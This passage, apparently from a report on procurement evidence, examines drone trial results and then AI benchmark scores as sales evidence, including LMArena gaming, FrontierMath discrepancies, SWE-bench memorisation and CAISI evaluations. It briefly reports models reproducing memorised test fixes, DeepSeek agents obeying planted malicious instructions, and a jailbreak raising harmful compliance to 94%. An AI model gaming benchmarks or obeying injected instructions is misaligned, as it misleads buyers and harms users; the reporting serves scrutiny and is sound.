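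The qualifying round also removed weak entrants. Any long-distance drone that could not fly 10 km was supposed to be eliminated, so the 11 platforms had already flown the distance that most drones failed to fly in Georgia. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* reports that the programme had earlier listed 48 companies with 78 types of drone. Only 19 companies flew in the final event. The courses also differed, since pine trees weakened the radio signals in Gauntlet 1, while Gauntlet 2 added jamming. The drones probably improved, but these two numbers can't show by how much.

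Gauntlet 2 is still good evidence that the drones have the range, since people who didn't work for the vendors flew them. It is even better evidence of usability, which a vendor can hardly demonstrate with its own expert pilots. The Pentagon now knows much more than anyone else about the drones' reliability. Each platform flew about 81 times on average, enough to estimate a rough hit rate, but the Pentagon keeps its scoring method and calculations secret, so another country's defence ministry can see which drone came first but can't work out how often it hit.

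Small differences in rank are weak evidence that one drone is better than another. In Gauntlet 1, Nokturnal AI scored 70.3 and got an order for 1,840 drones, while Ascent AeroSystems scored 70.1 and got an order for 1,600, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. At the maximum price of $5,000 each, the 0.2-point lead was worth an extra $1.2 million. Metz acknowledged that weather and differences between pilots had added noise to the results. The Pentagon needs cutoffs to allocate orders, but others should not conclude from the ranking that the eighth-placed drone is better than the tenth.

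*British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that officials called the first leaderboard a "snapshot" of how the invited vendors did in particular missions. The results of Gauntlet 2 supported that description. Skycutter fell to fourth at long distance and missed the close-quarters leaderboard, where XTEND Reality and Vector, which had won nothing in Gauntlet 1, came third and fourth.

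The programme also tests promises about production. The Gauntlet 1 winners were supposed to deliver all 22,320 drones within about four and a half months. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found from the official tracker that they had delivered 13,440 after more than five months. He blames a shortage of parts made outside China.

### Whether anyone scored autonomy

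Gauntlet 2's rules scored mission performance, the pilots' opinions, and the vendor's supply chain and production, with no separate category for autonomy. The rules mentioned automatic target recognition and the ability to continue after losing the control link as features that might help, and an official told vendors that these features were neither required nor pass/fail, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. Software could therefore earn points by making strikes faster, more accurate or easier for the pilot, as could anything else with the same effect.

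Skycutter's winning drone in Gauntlet 1 trailed a fibre-optic cable up to 20 km long, which kept the pilot in control where radio links were unreliable. Zoldi reports that many other successful attacks used some automatic guidance in the final approach. An army that only wants hits has no reason to prefer either method, but because both can succeed, a buyer can't cite the ranking as proof that a drone is autonomous.

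Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-distance mission in Gauntlet 2, announced that its drones had delivered "precise, autonomous engagement when it counted". The win shows that troops could find and hit targets with the drone, but not whether software or a soldier chose those targets. The flight logs could show which. Neros said more precisely that its Archer AI can fly itself to a target selected by the operator.

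Vendors could also ask for a separate "demo lane" to show abilities that the standard tasks missed, and the evaluators could consider the results. A demonstration of autonomy there would have the usual weakness of vendor demonstrations, because the vendor would have proposed what to show.

The claim that a drone "performed under jamming" also needs careful reading. American test ranges face tight limits on jamming because it can disrupt civilian aircraft and communications, and the official had no near-term solution to offer vendors. A good result in Colorado shows that a drone can cope with the jamming the range was allowed to use, but Russian jamming units do not face those limits.

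### Falcon Peak and common test standards

Each Gauntlet compares products at one event, but a buyer often has to compare a radar tested in March with one tested in September. The US military's Falcon Peak exercises, in which vendors bring equipment for detecting and stopping drones, are now part of an attempt to make such results comparable. The latest exercise, in September 2026, lasted a month and took place partly at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona.

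Brigadier General Matt Ross heads Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. In *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026), he said that every product tested since the Pentagon published common standards earlier in 2026 had been measured the same way. The task force puts the results in a central database, shares them with the armed services and other federal agencies, and uses AI agents to search them. Ross said he could search for a radar that detects small drones one to four kilometres away, costs at most $15,000, and ranks well against everything tested in the past ten years. He expected purchasing decisions from Falcon Peak in "days, not weeks".

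Nearly all of the ten years in his example came before the common standards, so the tool could rank a radar that was given an easy test in 2019 above a better one that was given a hard test in 2026. Ross acknowledged that the tool is "only as good as the data that goes into it". A careful officer would have the tool list the standard each product was tested against, and would read the original test report before buying.

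The task force had also promised industry that it would buy something. This persuades companies to pay for the trip to Arizona, but a sale after Falcon Peak may therefore show only that a product beat the others there. The same is true of a win in the Gauntlets, although the programme left the planned twelfth winning place in Gauntlet 1 empty, so it was apparently willing to turn down a weak entrant.

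### Stark, Helsing and Anduril

In late 2025 journalists reported poor results for three well-funded companies whose drones were already winning orders. The German start-up Stark makes the Virtus, a loitering munition like the Kargu-2. Stark took four to Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, launched two, and both missed, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark*. The Virtus also failed twice in a German army evaluation that October, and witnesses told the Financial Times that one drone veered off course, according to The Jerusalem Post.

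Four flights is a small sample, and even a drone that hits half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of missing all four times. For a drone that hits 90% of the time, the chance is 1 in 10,000, so the version flown in October almost certainly had a hit rate far below 90% in those conditions.

Days later, Germany was planning to give Stark, its rival Helsing and the arms maker Rheinmetall contracts of about €300 million each, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). UNITED24 Media reported that Germany's top general, Carsten Breuer, then announced a hit probability above 90% for both Stark's Virtus and Helsing's HX-2 in recent tests. The report doesn't give the number of flights, the distance or the level of jamming, so readers can't tell whether Stark had fixed its drone or the later tests were easier. Breuer was also answering critics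 of a purchase that his forces wanted to make.

The HX-2 shows the sharpest contrast between trial and combat results. It reached its target in five of 14 evaluated missions (36%) in Ukraine, and problems with the system itself caused most of the losses, according to data reported by Europarabct. Helsing responded that the drone had hit "close to or at 100 percent" in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and that written test reports document this. The company also said a Ukrainian unit had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones after testing it at the front (Militarnyi's *WELT*).

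With 14 missions, the true hit rate at the front could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%. That range is far below 100%, but the trial and combat figures may both be accurate, because a trial has milder jamming and no enemy fire. Helsing could help buyers by publishing the conditions in its test reports. The request for 1,000 drones is weaker evidence, since a unit short of weapons may want even a drone that hits a third of the time.

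The American company Anduril has had problems with its systems in both military tests and combat. Two of its Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in November 2025, one after falling 8,000 feet, according to Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running its Lattice software stopped during a US Navy exercise because they weren't following their instructions (The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*). Stopping may well have been the safe response, but stopped boats are of little use to a navy. Soldiers in Ukraine's security service found that Altius drones crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*.

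Anduril's spokesperson called the incidents that Reuters had documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and said the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. DroneXL (2025) noted that she gave no success rate. She had a fair point about the total, since two crashes in 400 tests would be a good record for a drone still in development. But nobody can calculate the rate without knowing how many other failures there were, and flight hours are weak evidence of how often a drone hits its target.

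### Failure as part of development

All three companies disputed what the reports implied. Stark also said that it had "crashed a hundred times" and that this was how it developed its drones, according to The Spectator Australia. Anduril called test failures an unavoidable part of development. A British defence ministry source told Resilience Media that a company with no failures probably isn't pushing hard enough.

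The German company Quantum Systems had trouble with jamming and data links when its reconnaissance drone first reached Ukraine. It admitted the faults, fixed them and became one of the best foreign suppliers there, according to Resilience Media. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) describes a similar pattern on a smaller scale in Alaska, where five companies brought prototypes to a jamming trial. Most were flying them outside a laboratory for the first time. The companies struggled at the start, but several had improved by the end of four days.

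Punishing every crash would also backfire, because companies would fail in private and buyers would learn less. A source told Resilience Media that the large contractors can already fail in private.

The argument explains a failure, but it does not make the vendor's earlier claim true. Four misses contradict the claims of a company selling its drone for use in war, but not those of a company that describes its drone as a prototype with no established hit rate. Nicholas Nelson, an investor in defence companies, told Resilience Media that "fake it till you make it" can be dangerous in this business, because soldiers depend on the product.

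A buyer can test whether a company has learned from its crashes by repeating the failed task with the new version and counting every launch. For the Virtus, that would mean going back to the conditions in Kenya with 20 drones instead of two.

### What "combat-proven" means

A vendor can call any product "combat-proven" if someone has used it in a war, and by that standard both the Altius and the HX-2 qualify. The phrase still sounds stronger than any trial result because combat provides what test ranges can't, including an enemy who jams, hides and adapts.

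Accounts of a weapon's combat record can vary with who reports it. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said that Altius drones had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars" of Russian equipment, while soldiers and former staff described a much weaker record, according to The Defense Post. Anduril had sent Ukraine about 100 Altius drones, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. If every drone hit, $200 million of damage, the least his claim could mean, would average $2 million per drone. That is possible, because a single air-defence system can cost tens of millions. But a few lucky strikes could account for the whole sum, so a buyer would want a list of strikes with dates, places and footage.

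Ukraine has a better source of records. Under a points scheme expanded in 2025, drone units upload video of their strikes, officials check the footage, and the units spend the points they earn on new drones and other equipment. Destroying a tank earned 40 points that year, and damaging one 20. The video makes it hard to invent a hit, and the officials who award the points don't work for a drone maker.

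The scheme measures confirmed damage, weighted by how much the government wants each kind of target destroyed. It does not measure a drone's hit rate, because units have no reason to upload videos of failed flights. The count therefore leaves out drones that fail at take-off, lose their link on the way or dive at a decoy. Suppose two models each have 150 confirmed hits, one from 300 launches and the other from 1,500. Both makers can advertise the same record, though one drone is five times as likely to hit.

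Some successful strikes also go unrecorded. If jamming cuts the pilot's video just before impact and software steers the drone the rest of the way, the unit may get no points unless a second drone films the explosion. Video evidence can therefore undercount the strikes that would support a claim of autonomy under jamming. It can also make a drone look more capable than it is if the best crews happen to prefer it.

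A buyer can estimate the number of unrecorded launches from a unit's stock records. If the unit received 500 drones in March and had 40 left at the end of the month, it used or lost 460. If 150 hits were confirmed, about a third of those drones reached a target. The buyer should ask for records from recent months that cover the version on sale, since a drone that did well against last year's jammers may do badly against this year's.

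### Trials at the vendor's expense

Importing countries also have reason to run their own trials because their conditions differ from those of the country where the product earned its reputation. India's procurement rules provide for field trials on a "no cost, no commitment" basis. The vendor pays to bring its equipment and staff, and the government doesn't have to buy anything afterwards. Indian forces can test the equipment where they would fight, such as in the deserts of Rajasthan and the high Himalayas, where thin air reduces propeller thrust and cold drains batteries.

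Competitive trials can eliminate products that seem adequate from their written specifications. When the Indian drone maker ideaForge won an army contract worth about $20 million in 2021, it said it had been the only bidder to meet the requirements in real-world tests. Buyers can also decline to sign a contract after choosing a winner. India flew six types of fighter jet in humid, desert and mountain conditions and picked the French Rafale in 2012, but never signed the planned contract for 126 jets. It later bought 36 through a separate agreement with the French government.

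Free trials suit fighter jets better than attack drones, which are destroyed when they hit their targets. The vendor bears the expense of each lost drone, so a company with no promise of an order will want to fly as few as possible, and small companies may stay away. With so few flights, the buyer learns little about the hit rate.

Gauntlet 2 combined both approaches. Vendors had to use up at least 20 drones in the qualifying round at their own expense, and the Pentagon then paid for 120 from each company that passed. At $4,500 per long-distance drone, that came to $540,000 per vendor, excluding warheads. An importing country could do the same on a smaller scale, with an unpaid round to eliminate drones that can't reach the target and a paid round for the two or three that can. Neighbouring countries with similar terrain could share the cost.

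## Benchmark scores as sales evidence

Benchmarks let a buyer compare AI models without a test range or a crew, because anyone with access to the models can give them the same questions. Developers publish benchmark scores on launch day, and companies that build products on the models repeat those scores. A vendor selling a chatbot to a city might advertise that its product "runs on a model that scores 92% on a leading benchmark". That figure describes how the underlying model answered questions the city didn't choose. The product's answers also depend on the vendor's instructions to the model and the documents it can look up.

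### How a score is made

To produce a benchmark score, a tester chooses the model version, the prompt, the tools the model may use, how long it may reason, how many answers to collect for each question, and how to grade them. Any of these choices can change the score by more than the gap between two rival products' scores.

When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, next to 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google had Gemini answer each question 32 times, with reasoning, and usually took the most common answer. GPT-4's figure came from one answer per question, after five worked examples. Gemini scored 83.7% when Google tested it that way, lower than GPT-4. Google published this figure in its technical report but left it out of the headline comparison.

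Tools matter most for programming tasks, where a model works through software, called a harness, that lets it read files, run code and try again. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing office, reports lower scores than other testers do on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) attributes the gap to probable differences in prompts, harnesses and limits on how much text the model may process.

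Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the effect of attempts and effort. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 136 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They added three close variants of each, which made 544 questions, and had 18 models answer every question six times. The same answers produce very different percentages, depending on what counts as a success:

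| What counts as a success | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at one question is right | 97.8% | 91.2% | 68.7% |
| At least one of four tries is right | 97.9% | 94.2% | 83.6% |
| All four tries are right | 97.5% | 87.8% | 52.6% |
| All 16 tries are right (four at each of four variants) | 92.4% | 63.0% | 18.6% |

A vendor of the weakest model could truthfully advertise 84%, while a buyer who needs the same answer every time should expect 53% or less.

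Many models also have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Raising it from low to maximum increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the 16-try measure from 35.3% to 67.6%. The customer pays for the extra reasoning, so a vendor that advertises the maximum-effort score but runs its chatbot on low effort to save money is selling a different product from the one that was tested.

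The grader can be a person, a program or another AI model. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade all 18 models, seven of which were other Gemini models. They then had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. That review would catch overly harsh grading of rival models, but not wrong answers from Gemini models that were marked right, because nobody reviewed the answers marked right. Most of the questions have short, definite answers, which leaves little room for bias.

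### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated d points above another should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.

In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on LMArena. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", whose answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected developers to.

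Meta answered that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and its head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. Neither statement explains why Meta advertised one version and released another. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

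*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then showed that the problem went beyond one entry. The researchers assembled records of two million contests between 243 models and found that LMArena had let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in a single month before the Llama 4 launch. Since the best of several scores tends to be too high, a company with 27 tries has an advantage over a company with one, even if its models are no better.

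The study also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of LMArena's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This suggests that developers can train models to suit LMArena. It doesn't show how far a model would climb in the live ranking, because ArenaHard uses LMArena-style requests but an AI judge.

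Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on LMArena. Cohere began the study after noticing that the site showed its model to visitors less often than others. Cohere's stake in the results is a reason to check the study's counts, most of which come from public records, but picking the best of many versions would still inflate a model's score.

LMArena disputed the study. It said that the study contained errors, that LMArena had publicly described pre-release testing since March 2024, and that a developer who submits fewer models isn't treated unfairly. It also saw no point in showing scores for models that the public can't use. The last point is reasonable for a visitor choosing a chatbot, but a buyer needs at least the number of versions tested to know how much to discount the best version's score.

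After the Llama 4 dispute, LMArena added the downloadable version to its ranking, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and tightened its policy. After the study by Singh and colleagues, it promised a new way of choosing which models visitors see. It did not accept the study's main recommendation, that every submitted model's score stay public and that private versions be limited, for example to three at a time.

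Even a fair vote measures which answer people prefer, not whether it is correct. A resident who asks whether a garage needs a permit may well prefer a friendly, confident answer that is wrong, because they don't know the rules well enough to spot the mistake.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, when no other model had passed 2%. In April 2025, after OpenAI released o3, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

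Chance doesn't explain the difference between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%. Epoch used 290 problems, which gives its score a margin of about 3.5 points either way. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, allowed more computing per problem, or run an earlier set of 180 problems. OpenAI had said at the launch that the 25% came from aggressive computing settings, and its chart also showed a lower result close to Epoch's. An OpenAI employee later said that the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use.

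According to these explanations, the December figure was accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but no customer could buy that system. Anyone who remembered "25%" when o3 went on sale in April would have expected more than twice the score Epoch found.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. It had access to most of the problems and solutions, and its promise not to train on them was only verbal. Epoch disclosed the funding on the day OpenAI announced o3, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch's staff said their contract had prevented earlier disclosure and they should have negotiated harder. The low score in April is some evidence that OpenAI hadn't trained o3 on the answers, since a model that had memorised them would have done better.

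Epoch has since kept some problems from OpenAI, including 20 of the 50 in a harder tier that it added in 2025. It can now check whether OpenAI's models do much better on the problems that OpenAI owns than on the withheld ones. The comparison is rough, because one extra solution out of 20 moves the score by five percentage points.

### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug in open-source software. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and writes a fix. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, and the fix counts only if every test passes. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after engineers removed tasks with unfair tests from the original SWE-bench.

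In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention. Another 26 tasks had tests for faults that the description didn't mention.

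The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing. Those 82 tasks are about 16% of all 500, so a model that had never seen the tests would probably score no higher than the low or mid 80s. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

The other fault, which raises scores, is that the tasks and their repairs are on public websites that developers use to train models. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some repairs. When given one task's identifying number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task description and the exact repair, with line numbers.

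A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to a later release of the software that contained the fix. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points out of 100. OpenAI does not say how many the model solved from memory, but even half would be worth more than the typical lead of one entry over the next, which Xu and colleagues put at 0.8 points.

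A rival, Anthropic, held the top score when OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench, so OpenAI had some reason to draw attention away from the benchmark. But OpenAI's evidence counts against its own model too, and anyone can inspect the flawed tests. Anthropic kept publishing SWE-bench scores. When it launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that the model's lead over its predecessor held after it excluded tasks that showed signs of memorisation. That addresses the problem well for comparing two Anthropic models, but a buyer comparing Anthropic with Google would need both companies to exclude the same tasks.

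OpenAI moved to the newer SWE-bench Pro. It found some signs of memorisation in that set too, though no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. SWE-bench Pro is also partly public, so its scores will probably become less informative as developers collect new training data.

### What outside testers add

An outside tester can at least run every model under the same rules. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models by combining several benchmarks into an index, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its launch in September 2026. The firm's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 points, the same as its predecessor, although OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per unit of text for the new model. On the firm's separate index for programming agents, it scored two points higher than its predecessor while using a third as much text. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports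 that OpenAI was promoting it as its most intelligent model, and that a second tester, Vals AI, saw no major advance either. These results still gave buyers a reason to switch if they wanted a programming agent, but little reason if they wanted a permit chatbot.

Index scores go out of date quickly. The day after that test, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index. It removed GPQA Diamond, a science exam on which the best models had scored too close to full marks to tell apart, and gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming". By mid-November GPT-6 Astra scored about 57, judging by Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse, because the new version of the index was harder. A salesperson who compared its 61 from September with a rival's 60 from November would be using scores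 from two different tests.

The firm's figures on guessing are more useful for the city. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets the model say it doesn't know. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis found that in November GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. The firm's October figures for that rate were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

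Suppose two chatbots each get 1,000 permit questions. The first knows the answer to 700 and guesses on 59% of the rest, so it gives 177 wrong answers. The second knows only 600 but guesses on 4% of the rest, so it gives 16. The first chatbot is more accurate, and one in five of the answers it gives is wrong. For the second it is about one in 40. A vendor of the first could advertise its accuracy and never mention the guesses. (With the city's rules in front of it, either model might guess much less, so the city should measure this on its own questions.)

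The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what many buyers want to know. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using about 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. A person compares the AI agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

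In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could move the 41.3% by about six points either way, so it doesn't explain a 20-point lead. Anthropic published the comparison in its own announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. A buyer would want to know who judged the projects, whether the judges knew which model had done each one, and whether OpenAI's model had an equally good harness.

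The client also can't tell from the result which projects will fail. If an agent completes 41 out of 100 jobs acceptably, the client must still pay someone to check all 100 and redo 59. That could still save money on product animations, where a client sees a bad result at once, but it could be a poor deal for structural drawings, where errors are harder to spot.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures the opposite end of the scale, the easy tasks that a model should never get wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to get all 16 tries right. The drop is partly simple multiplication, since any one failure spoils the set. To see how the measure works, take a model that answers a question correctly five times out of six. Its single-try score is 83%. The chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

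(5/6) × (4/5) × (3/4) × (2/3) = 1/3

or 33%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the 16-try measure.

About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. A buyer can find the consistent failures with one try per question, but the intermittent ones will often slip through an acceptance test and appear later in use. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. A vendor that cites a model's mathematics score to sell photo inspection is therefore offering evidence of the wrong skill.

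There are reasons not to read the 86% as a general failure rate. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of older models had failed, so a random easy question would produce fewer errors. Four people attempted each original question with pen and paper, and their answers were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone to answer all four variants four times, and a tired person might do worse than GPT-6.2 Astra at that. Refusals also counted as failures, which seems right for a buyer because a refused question goes unanswered. This affected only Anthropic's models and lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points.

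The researchers have published about a fifth of the questions and kept the rest private. Google wrote the benchmark, but its models came third and fifth, behind two from OpenAI.

### Governments that test models themselves

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. It tests American models before release under voluntary agreements, which it extended to Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST also lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations for the General Services Administration's purchases. CAISI's best-known published work is about Chinese models.

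In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more programming and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, that model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

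The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 gives a clearer view of the method. CAISI ran the model on cloud-based chips with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure that it had set the model up correctly. It had chosen its nine benchmarks before seeing any results. To combine them, it used a formula from school testing in which each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

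chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

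CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. The benchmarks show where the disagreement comes from:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond, public) | 90% | 91% |
| Mathematics (2025 practice exam, public) | 97% | 92% |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified, public) | 74% | 79% |
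| Programming (PortBench, private to CAISI) | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond, built by CAISI) | 32% | 46% |

One explanation is that DeepSeek's training data contained material from the public tests. Another is that its model really is good at exam questions but weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, which the last three benchmarks measure. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way, a buyer who relied on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected would have expected too much of the model.

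The eight-month figure is less reliable than the scores. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects. DeepSeek did badly on hacking and abstract puzzles, which had only one benchmark each but each counted as much as three mathematics contests together. A tester who gave most of the weight to mathematics would have reported a much shorter lag from the same results. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

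### When the tester's government is also a seller

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also runs a programme to promote exports of American AI. When CAISI's 2025 evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST included his statement in the same release as the findings. CAISI was far more careful, writing that the report did not assert any model's superiority "on any specific task or in general" and that its measurements had known limitations, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. A foreign ministry choosing between American and Chinese models therefore has good reason to rely on the report's tables rather than on Lutnick's statement.

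The tables are fairly credible. CAISI fixed the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that DeepSeek failed. The 2026 evaluation also includes results unfavorable to American vendors. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%, whereas the 2025 evaluation had found a comparable American model cheaper on average. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks but not PortBench, and the private and restricted tests account for much of the gap. Keeping questions secret stops developers from training on the answers, but it also means everyone else has to trust the tester.

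A second tester from another country would help. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten tries. In 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, it never took full control of a target, while the leading models did so in an average of 20.

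The testers warned that the simulated network had no defenders. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't show what a customer could do with those models. Full ability is the right thing to measure for an official deciding whether a model is dangerous, but a company choosing a security assistant needs a test with the safeguards on.

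Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that regular joint tests would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the findings as protectionism. Its author, a former State Department official who favours restricting Chinese models, suggests adding testers from countries such as India and Poland. A Chinese developer could object to both the American and British testers because the two countries are close allies. A matching Indian result would be more persuasive, especially to buyers outside the alliance.

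Joint testing doesn't help if governments withhold the results. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Kimi K3 assessment still appeared in July, but without the section on Chinese propaganda and censorship that earlier evaluations had included. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick in August to explain both changes. That month the White House also declined to publish a model evaluation framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so those developers know more than buyers do about how the government evaluates models.

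By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Two former officials said the administration had asked the office's staff to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some observers hope this will raise the office's budget, which is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass American companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the office out of the Commerce Department, because Commerce's mission of economic growth can conflict with safety testing. A move would reduce the conflict with export promotion but wouldn't force anyone to publish findings.

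### Test software that no vendor controls

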